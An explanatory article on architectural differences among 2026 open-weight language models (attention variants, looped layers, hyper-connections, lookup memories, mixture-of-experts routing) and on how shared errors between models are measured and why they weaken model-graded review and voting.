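# Architectural differences among frontier language models and whether they make errors less alike

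## How language models are built and how shared errors are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Chatbots, coding agents and automated graders all run on such networks. Nearly all the leading models are based on the transformer, a design from 2017. Developers have since changed parts of it, mostly so that processing long texts takes fewer computing resources, and a few have replaced the way the model produces text.

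Those changes may save money or raise the average score, but whether they also affect which questions a model gets wrong is a separate issue. Two models may fail on the same questions or on different ones, whether or not they share a design. Settling the issue requires knowing what a model consists of and how to tell a shared mistake from a coincidence.

### One token's path through a transformer

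A language model processes text as tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, produces them by keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. For example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, and its network has 36 layers.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of learned numbers, in a table. The vector for "is" initially contains no information about France or capitals. After the last layer, it has to yield a high probability for "Paris", so the layers must add that information.

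*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. Each token position has a vector, which the paper calls the residual stream, that equals the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back through what is called a residual connection. A layer's contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Every block in the stack has two layers that work this way: an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately.

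In the attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "is", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including "is". Each product is a relevance score. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote this for all tokens at once:

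Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Dividing by √dₖ keeps scores from growing with the number of entries. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token and leave almost no gradient to learn from.

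The formula alone would let a token draw on later tokens. To prevent this, Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Attention is called full when each token can draw on every earlier one, and most variants that need less computation restrict this to some of the earlier tokens.

A single set of weights is called an attention head. Models run many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The usual reason, as machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, is that one head can pick up short local links while another picks up broader relations of meaning. The 2017 model had 8 heads per layer. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values to save memory, a method called grouped-query attention (GQA).

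The feed-forward layer is simpler. In the 2017 version it stretches a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and squeezes the result back to 512:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Qwen3-8B uses a slightly different function in the middle. It is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all the feed-forward weights.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector for "is" by one more matrix and gets 151,669 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these into probabilities. A sampling program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A model that generates text this way, with each token conditioned on all the earlier ones, is called autoregressive. The original transformer also had an encoder, a second stack that processed the source sentence for translation. Most current models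 keep only the decoder, the stack that generates text, so they are called "decoder-only".

### Why memory grows with the text

Generating a thousand tokens means running the network a thousand times, and without stored results, most of that work would be repetition. No token can draw on later ones, so the keys and values of "The capital of France" stay the same when "Paris" is added. The serving software stores them in the KV cache. It does not store queries, because the model needs each query only at the step that computes it.

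Raschka calculates the cache size for Qwen3-8B. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. Each token therefore needs 4,096 bytes per layer, or 144 KiB across all 36 layers. At 32,768 tokens the cache is 4.5 GiB, and Raschka adds that eight conversations of that length need about 36 GiB before any overhead. Conversations on a server can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. Without GQA the cache would be four times as large.

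To produce each new token, attention reads all the stored keys and values again, so a long conversation slows generation as well as filling memory. Most of the architectural variety among current models comes from attempts to reduce the memory use and the slowdown by storing less per token, reading only some of the tokens, or replacing the cache in most layers with a summary of fixed size.

### What else can make two models differ

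Architecture is the fixed pattern of computation in a model: how many layers it has, of what kinds, in what order, and with what connections. It does not include the values of the weights, which are set during training. It also excludes the training data, the tokenizer, and post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. For example, the architecture of the Qwen3 models did not determine the Qwen Team's decisions to train them on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects and then teach them step-by-step reasoning through worked examples and reinforcement learning.

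Released models mix these ingredients in ways that make their effects hard to separate. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* included several examples as of late November 2026. Fireworks took Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and post-trained it to reason more briefly without changing its architecture. A research model released that month combined the layer plan of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the tokenizer of DeepSeek V4. Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3 in both training and architecture, because Moonshot post-trained it further and converted 24 of its attention layers to a sparser kind. If K3 and K3.1 Pro miss different questions, their answers alone cannot show which change was responsible.

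Controlled experiments show that a model's choice of tokenizer matters. *TokSuite* (2025) supplies 14 models with the same architecture, data and starting weights that differ only in their tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and its main comparison fixes the architecture, the text and the amount of training. In that study, tokenizer choice affected how well the models predicted text in every language, and languages with little training data were the most sensitive. This is direct evidence about prediction quality but not about which questions a model gets wrong, though the two are probably related.

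Models can also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the text in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in the seed. The models' predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and after that slowly converged again only in the larger models. Agreement was highest on frequent tokens and function words and lower on rare tokens and content words, which carry most factual knowledge.

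A same-data comparison trains different architectures on the same text. This is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of architecture, but it is expensive, and researchers often use small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, varied widely in benchmark accuracy from seed to seed. The variation remained substantial when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed. A small gap between two architectures, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that architecture caused it.

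### Why raw agreement misleads

Accuracy does not measure how much two models' predictions overlap. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of one model fine-tuned under two seeds, where both versions score 60% but only 20% of their individual predictions overlap.

How often two models agree mostly reflects how accurate they are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy match on only half. Agreement of 70% would therefore be a sign of real similarity between the two weaker models, even though it is lower than the 82% that the stronger models reach by chance.

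Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction for comparing image classifiers with people. Count the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong; this is the observed overlap. Compute the overlap that two independent systems would show, given accuracies p₁ and p₂:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the excess over chance, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

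k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, applied to whether each answer is correct rather than to which answer was given. A kappa of zero means the two systems' errors overlap as much as expected by chance. One means they miss exactly the same questions, and a negative value means their errors overlap less than expected by chance.

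Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 10 wrong. Both are 90% accurate in every row below, and the rows differ only in how many questions both models get wrong.

| Questions both miss | Questions both get right | Observed overlap | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 100% | 1 |

Raw agreement is at least 80% for every pair in the table, even a pair with no errors in common. A user who wants a second opinion would much prefer the pair in the top row, but can't identify that pair from the accuracy scores.

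The correction treats every question as equally hard, but real tests mix easy questions with hard ones. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each model is right 80% of the time, independently. Each model still scores 90%, but because all the errors fall in the hard half, both are wrong on 2% of the questions instead of the 1% the formula predicts, and error consistency is 0.11. Any two models that do worse on the same questions can therefore be expected to score above zero, even if they work differently inside. Geirhos and colleagues make the related point that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

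The score for two nearly identical models is a useful reference point. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of fifty pre-training runs, applies Cohen's kappa to the multiple-choice answers of the same model trained with different seeds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studies models that judge which of two responses is better. It reports the correlation between their errors, which equals error consistency when two models are equally accurate. Two judges that differed only in the seed of their fine-tuning had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. The useful range in that experiment therefore ran from about a quarter to a bit over a third, and 0.24 is far from proof that errors were nearly independent. These were small models on a hard task, where much of the error is probably guesswork, and the upper end of the range may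 well be higher for stronger models.

### The same wrong answer

Error consistency records only whether each answer was right. If two models are asked for the date of a treaty signed in 1659, and one answers 1648 and the other 1713, error consistency counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) list this as one of the measure's shortcomings in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They extend error consistency into a measure called CAPA, which distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the models' output probabilities.

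A simpler measure is error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues used it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) to compare several hundred models on public leaderboards. The third row of the table has five questions that both models get wrong. Error agreement is 0.8 if they choose the same wrong option on four of those questions and zero if they never do. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

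The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong should be compared with the rate expected by chance. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models that pick wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time. One of the leaderboards has questions with three to ten options, mostly ten, and Kim and colleagues put the random rate for it at 0.127.

Even this baseline underestimates how often independent models would agree, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on Colombian law and found that those which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared training text may explain part of this agreement. Question design may explain another part, since a well-written wrong option can mislead any test-taker with partial knowledge, however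 they reason. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using as its baseline the rate at which other models choose the same wrong option on the same question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead uses a baseline that adjusts for models' tendency to favor certain answer positions.

Figures from different papers are often not comparable, even when the measures have similar names. The measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* divides the number of identical errors by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong, while Kim and colleagues' error agreement divides it by the number in which both are wrong. The pair above made five joint errors, four of them identical, so its error agreement is 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The other measure gives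 4 out of 15, or 0.27. On a test with only two options, every joint error is identical, so error agreement is always 1 and therefore uninformative.

### What overlap costs

Developers now routinely have one model grade, filter or review another's output, and the reviewer can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same one. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The inflation tended to be larger for models from the judge's own company. Shared errors also make voting less useful. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent voters equivalent to a group of n whose errors have an average correlation r: n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Ten judges built from five small open-weight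 models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation among frontier judges was almost unchanged on their main dataset after they adjusted for question difficulty. Difficulty could make strong models' errors more alike because only the hardest questions are left for them to miss. However, they measured difficulty by the small models' failures, which may not capture what is hard for a large one. The formula also describes statistical information, not the accuracy of the vote. On the same dataset, the three frontier judges counted as only 1.4 independent votes under the formula but were 93.3% accurate,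 while a mixed group of eleven that included weaker judges counted as 3.8 and was 91.5% accurate.

On the Colombian questions, the majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the group nearly always produced the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which used a sample of only 46 questions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, so discarding unsure answers would not have removed those errors.

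### Four views of what architecture contributes

The study that introduced error consistency gives an early reason to doubt that a buyer could get a more independent reviewer by choosing a model with a different architecture. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks with human observers on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with misleading textures. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with other people, whatever the networks' architecture, while the consistency between networks and people was close to zero on two of the three tests. But all sixteen were convolutional networks, one broad family, and all had learned from the same collection of images. The networks may have agreed because their designs differed too little to matter, but the shared training images would explain the result equally well.

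The dispute over language models involves the same ambiguity, and there are four main positions. The first is that frontier designs have converged, and their remaining differences affect cost and speed but rarely the answers. The second is that fixed-memory layers, which compress all earlier text into a state of constant size, fail on different problems than full attention does. The third is that all autoregressive models are fundamentally similar, and the only real departure is a different way of generating text. An example is the diffusion language model, which starts from masked or noisy text and fills in many positions over several passes. The fourth is that training data determines which mistakes a model makes, so models trained on the same text will make similar mistakes even if their layers differ.

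## The view that designs have converged and the rest is cost

Developers build nearly all the leading open-weight models from one short list of parts. On this view, the remaining differences are about cost. Labs change a layer to make long texts cheaper to process, and keep the change if the model stays about as good. A buyer who chose a model to review another model's work because its layers were arranged unusually would then pay a different price, but the two models' errors would be no less alike.

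Raschka has put this view most clearly. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025), Raschka asks whether developers have made real breakthroughs since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". After surveying ten releases from early 2026, Raschka concludes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) that modeling performance is "likely not attributed to the architecture design itself", and credits data quality and the training recipe instead. Raschka describes all ten designs as descendants of the original GPT.

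### The case for convergence

Labs usually test a new part with an ablation. They train two otherwise identical models, one with the old part and one with the new, and compare their loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss matches and the new part needs less compute or memory, the lab has a good reason to adopt it.

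Many parts now in common use passed a test of this kind. Gemma 3 uses five sliding-window layers, which read only the most recent tokens, for each layer of full attention. Raschka recounts that Google's ablations showed minimal effect on quality. Cohere runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel rather than in sequence, and reports similar quality with higher throughput.

Labs also improve their models without changing the design. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the configuration files of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, two models from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and found them identical apart from a software version field. Z.ai changed the post-training to make the model better at long coding tasks. Moonshot likewise used the same text architecture for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6, and K2.7 Code in June.

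Different designs often perform equally well. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Arcee AI, uses sliding-window attention and a gate on its attention output. Z.ai's older GLM-4.5 has neither, but Raschka notes that the two models scored practically the same before post-training.

The memory savings are large. Raschka estimates that MiniMax M2.5, which uses plain GQA in all 62 layers, stores 248 KiB of keys and values per token, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has twelve times as many parameters, stores 33 KiB. Each 100,000-token conversation on a server therefore takes up about 24 GiB with MiniMax M2.5 and 3 GiB with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lab that could save that much memory without losing quality would hardly need another reason to change its design.

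### What labs released in 2026

Raschka's gallery provides a rough census of open-weight models, with 93 cards dated between January 1 and November 23, 2026. By the "decoder type" that Raschka gives each one, 51 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models that use only attention to move information between tokens. MoE models send each token to a few of many feed-forward "experts". Another 28 are hybrids, which replace some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation, and 14 are dense models with attention only.

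Each card counts once, so a fine-tune or a refresh of an older model counts as a separate release. Models that mix sliding windows with full attention count as attention-only. Four of the hybrids, all from Liquid AI, use short convolutions, which combine a handful of neighboring tokens; the other 24 use fixed-memory layers. The count includes GLM-5.4, although Z.ai had promised its weights but not yet released them. The gallery is one person's selection. Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that it covers text models and the language part of multimodal ones. These 93 cards include no diffusion language models.

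The table below shows nine large models from the gallery. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed vector per token, and "sparse" means that a layer reads only selected earlier tokens. All nine are MoE models, so only a small share of their parameters is active for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention type | Layer mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8T | 104B | Sparse MLA, with Kimi Delta Attention (fixed-memory) | 69 fixed-memory, 24 sparse MLA |
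| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | Compressed attention, partly sparse | 61 compressed |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1T | 52B | Sparse MLA | 72 sparse MLA |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816B | 42B | GQA | 46 sliding-window, 16 full |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 770B | 49B | Sparse MLA | 78 sparse MLA |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | About 750B | Not listed | Sparse MLA, with a short window on the second pass | 26 run once, 28 run twice, 24 run once |
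| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552B, plus a 196B lookup memory | 8B reading, 16B writing | Compressed and sliding-window attention | 20 encoder, 20 decoder |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 550B | 55B | GQA, with Mamba-2 (fixed-memory) | 48 fixed-memory, 12 GQA |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 397B | 17B | GQA, with Gated DeltaNet (fixed-memory) | 45 fixed-memory, 15 GQA |

Moonshot, Mistral, Tencent and Z.ai have all adopted versions of DeepSeek's sparse attention. But the table also includes three hybrids, a model that runs some layers twice and one with an encoder, so "the same parts" is only loosely true.

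Hybrids also became more common during the year, making up 11 of the 45 releases from January through June and 17 of the 48 after that. Some of the rise comes from reuse, since five of the later 17 used another company's layer plan unchanged.

### Equal averages can hide different errors

Two models with equal loss, like two with equal accuracy, can make different mistakes. For example, one model might give the correct next token a probability of 0.9 in a chemistry text and 0.1 in a legal one, while a second model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.2, but each does badly on the text the other predicts well. Real models trained on the same text are unlikely to differ that much, but matching losses don't rule it out.

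Released models show a milder version of this. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model with MLA, performs about as well on average as gpt-oss-120B and the hybrid Qwen3-Next, but Raschka observes that it is better on some tasks and worse on others. The models' training data also differ, so architecture may not be the reason.

The same problem weakens the other half of Raschka's claim, that data and training recipes "likely" explain performance. Raschka concedes that datasets, training techniques and settings vary widely among released models and that developers often document them badly. If so, comparing these models can't isolate the effect of data any better than the effect of design. The claim is therefore a reasonable, informed judgment rather than a measured result.

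Some of Raschka's own examples also count against a strict version of the view. In DeepSeek's ablations for an earlier model, MLA did better than standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values, while GQA did worse. Raschka attributes much of GLM-5's improvement over GLM-4.7 to the increase in parameters from 355 billion to 744 billion. Size is part of a model's architecture, but people don't usually mean size when they ask whether two designs differ in kind.

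### Looped layers

Several 2026 designs depart further from the standard stack. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, but a looped transformer repeats some layers with the same weights, which adds computation without adding parameters. The idea dates from 2018, but only four of the 93 cards describe models that use it, three of them from October and November.

Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on November 20, has 24 layers. The first six run once, the middle twelve three times and the last six once, for 48 layer applications per token. Each pass through the middle layers starts from the output of the first six. The second and third passes also receive a signal from the previous pass, and a learned gate controls how much of it gets through.

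GLM-5.4 followed three days later. It runs the middle 28 of its 78 layers twice, for 106 layer applications in total. On the second pass, these layers read the distant tokens they selected on the first pass, plus a window of 128 tokens. Raschka estimates that the part of the cache that keeps growing with the text takes 93 KiB per token, the same as in GLM-5.2, which has no loop.

Without such an arrangement, looping saves less than one might expect. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka examines Nanbeige 4.2, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs only 22 layers' worth of weights, but about as much computation as a model with 44 distinct layers. Its KV cache is also as large, because the vectors entering each layer differ on the second pass and produce different keys and values. When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between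 the passes, the model got worse.

The makers of both November models claim more ability for a given size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents looping as a way to do more reasoning per token and reach the right answer in fewer tokens. It also says the model runs faster than others that perform similarly. Z.ai, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *GLM-5.4* (2026), describes its loop as a way to make the network deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters, but Andreas Maier's *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (2026) points out that the announcement included no benchmark scores for the model.

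An independent test of Inkling 2 Mini supports the claimed reduction in computation better than the claim about tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B, a dense hybrid. Inkling 2 Mini used about 2.8 times less computation but wrote about 38% more tokens. It is an MoE model and Qwen3.8 27B is not, so the loop may not explain much of the difference in computation.

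*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarizes, isolates the effect of looping better. It runs the middle half of an MoE model's layers twice, with narrower layers and more experts to keep computation per token, total parameters and cache size about equal to those of an ordinary model. It estimates that the looped version needs 6.8 to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. Raschka has called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak", and the result fits the convergence view well because the gain, though real, is in efficiency.

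Other experiments fit that view less well. *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka also describes, found that looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step math problems. A separate 3.5-billion-parameter looped model stopped improving on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, after about eight loops, while its scores on math word problems and programming improved with additional loops.

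So looping seems to help a model reason but not recall facts. A looped model with the same average score as an ordinary one might therefore make fewer reasoning errors and more factual ones, which is a plausible way for a "tweak" to change which mistakes a model makes. This is an inference from separate tests, and checking it would require comparing the two models' wrong answers question by question.

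### Several residual streams

Another departure changes the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Hyper-connections replace the single sum with several parallel ones, often four. Each layer takes a weighted mix of the streams as its input, and the model then updates every stream:

input to the layer: u = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄

new stream i: xᵢ′ = Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + Mᵢ₃x₃ + Mᵢ₄x₄ + bᵢF(u)

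Here x₁ to x₄ are the streams and F is the attention or feed-forward layer. The weights a and b control how the layer reads and writes, and the matrix M controls how the streams mix. With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary residual connection.

M is risky because a deep model applies a matrix like it at every layer, so a slight tendency to enlarge or shrink the streams compounds. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of M to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to one. This lets the mixing step move information between streams but prevents it from amplifying the total.

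Extra streams add computation, so a lab that only wanted a cheaper model would have no reason to use them. DeepSeek proposed mHC to get better results and accepted slightly slower training in return. Since DeepSeek V4 came out in April, Motif Technologies, Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team, Tencent and Baidu have all released models with mHC or something close to it. These releases are hard to reconcile with the view that cost explains every design change. They are weak evidence about errors, though, because nothing in the mechanism obviously favors one kind of question over another.

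### Lookup memories for word sequences

A transformer normally has to work out from separate tokens that "New", "York" and "City" name one place. A lookup memory stores a learned vector for short token sequences like this, known as n-grams. The model uses a hash function, a fixed formula, to turn the last few tokens into a row number, then adds the vector from that row to its calculation. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. With several hash functions, two sequences are unlikely to share a row under every one.

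These tables can be very large because the model reads only a few rows at a time. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental hybrid from August, has 125 billion parameters in its core and 51 billion more in n-gram vectors, stored in about 320 million rows. The Chinese company Meituan used n-gram tables in a small model in January and in a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in November. The tables in the larger model hold about 135 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has a 196-billion-parameter memory of this type, called Engram.

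The tables are appealing partly because they add capacity with almost no computation. DeepSeek also argues that Engram can make a model more capable. If the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases, more of the network should be free for reasoning.

A lookup memory could plausibly change a model's factual errors, because what the memory retrieves depends on the exact wording. The model might recall a fact about a person when the name is spelled the usual way but miss it when the spelling is rare. Models without such a memory are also sensitive to wording, so the difference may only be one of degree.

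### The causal encoder-decoder

The most unusual layout in the gallery belongs to a model released on September 10, which Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) identifies as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The model splits its 40 layers evenly between an encoder and a decoder. In the original transformer's encoder, each token could draw on the whole source sentence, including later words. In V4.1-Flash the encoder is causal, so each token draws only on earlier ones, and the model can keep extending the encoded text as it writes.

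In a standard stack, each attention layer computes its own keys and values from its input. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder layers take their long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output. Most of a long prompt can therefore skip the decoder, which is presumably why the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating output. Its long-range cache grows by about 3.1 KiB per token, less than half the 6.7 KiB of the earlier V4-Flash.

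Those figures suggest that the layout was meant to lower cost, but it could also affect answers. In an ordinary model, later layers can use a representation of earlier tokens suited to their depth. Here all 20 decoder layers use the same final summary of each distant token, so any detail the encoder dropped is unavailable to all of them. Any resulting errors would probably show up more in long documents than in short exam questions. V4.1-Flash also differs from V4-Flash in its size and its Engram memory, so comparing the two would not isolate the encoder's effect.

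New parts also soon become common. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, from August, combines fixed-memory layers in the style of Moonshot's Kimi models with DeepSeek's sparse attention and four mHC streams, as Raschka describes in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Three months later, Z.ai built GLM-5.4 without fixed-memory layers and added a loop instead. Labs have more parts to choose from than before, but they copy them so quickly that a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will work.

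## Mixture-of-experts layers and their effect on behavior

The largest open-weight models handle attention in different ways, but almost all have MoE layers, which let a model store more in its weights without using all of them on every token. A router picks each token's experts, which introduces an abrupt choice that dense models lack. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other. Routing might make a model's output less stable, or it might divide the model's knowledge among specialized experts that make different errors.

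### One token's path through a routed layer

Take a layer with 256 experts, of which each token uses eight. Tencent's Hy4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both have this arrangement, as Raschka's gallery records, and DeepSeek V3 had it in December 2024. The router is a learned matrix W with one column per expert. Multiplying the token's vector x by this matrix gives 256 scores:

s = xW

The router keeps the eight highest scores and discards the other 248. Softmax then turns the eight remaining scores into weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the eight experts compute. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write out this version, which the Qwen3 models use:

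gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts only

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose the eight highest scores are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0. Their weights are about 0.33, 0.20, 0.12, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.04, so the top two experts supply more than half of the output. If the ninth-highest score is 0.999, that expert contributes nothing, although its score is almost the same as the eighth.

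The next block repeats the selection with its own router and its own 256 experts. Hy4 has 77 such layers. Each router can choose eight of its 256 experts in about 410 trillion ways, so two tokens rarely follow the same path through the whole model.

Many models add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of which experts the router selects. Raschka (2025) traces the idea to DeepSpeedMoE, a 2022 paper that found better overall performance with a shared expert than without one. This is probably because a shared expert can learn common patterns once, so that many routed experts don't each have to learn them and have more room to specialize. Meta nevertheless left the shared expert out of Muse Spark Open.

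| Model | Routed experts used per token | Shared experts | Share of all parameters active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 of 896 | 2 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 6 of 384 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Hy4 | 8 of 256 | 1 | 6.4% |
| Muse Spark Open | 8 of 256 | None | 5.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4 of 128 | 1 | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4, MoE version | 8 of 128 | 1 | 15.1% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses a larger share of its parameters than of its routed experts for each token, because attention, shared experts and any dense layers run for every token. Hy4, for example, uses 3.1% of its routed experts but 6.4% of its parameters.

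Each layer of Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model has 768 learned experts and, unusually, 128 "identity" experts that return their input unchanged. A token that the router sends to several identity experts gets less computation than one it sends only to learned experts, so the amount of computation varies with the text.

### Load balancing

Without some correction, a few experts tend to receive most of the tokens. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves faster, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens. The unused experts then waste memory. Imbalance also slows computation, because developers spread the experts over many chips and every chip must wait for the busiest one.

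The classic remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. If N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives it, the penalty is proportional to

N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

With four experts, one choice per token and a perfectly even load, the load-balancing penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to the same expert with certainty, the penalty is 4. Training to reduce it therefore spreads tokens across the experts, but can also push a token away from the expert that would have predicted the next word best.

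A newer method adds a small bias to each expert's score. During training, the bias rises for underused experts and falls for overloaded ones. It affects only which experts rank in the top eight, and the original scores still determine the weights in the sum. A 295-billion-parameter preview model that Tencent released in April 2026 combines such a bias with sigmoid scores, which rate each expert separately on a scale from zero to one.

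Both methods limit how specialized an expert can become. An expert that handled only Finnish poetry would go unused in most batches, so the balancing would route other text to it.

### Experts in a compressed space

Several 2026 models shrink each token's vector before passing it to the experts, a design often called latent MoE. One matrix maps the vector to a smaller one, the selected experts process the smaller vector, and another matrix maps their combined output back to full size. A vision-language model that NVIDIA built on Nemotron 3 Super reduces the vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 this way. It sends each token to 22 of 512 experts, and a shared expert processes the full vector.

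An expert whose input and output vectors are a quarter as long needs about a quarter of the weights, if its inner layer stays the same size. NVIDIA's 22 compressed experts therefore need about as much computation as five or six full-width ones, not counting the two extra matrices. The chips also send one another less data. These reductions leave room for more experts, which probably explains how Moonshot could use 896 per layer.

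Compression could lose details that a routed expert needs. A full-width shared expert can still use those details because it receives the uncompressed vector. Muse Spark Open has no shared expert, but it only halves the vector, from 8,192 numbers to 4,096.

### Why some models stay dense

None of the 14 attention-only dense models from 2026 in Raschka's gallery has more than 33 billion parameters. The smallest MoE model from that year has 6.8 billion, so developers use both designs across a wide range of sizes.

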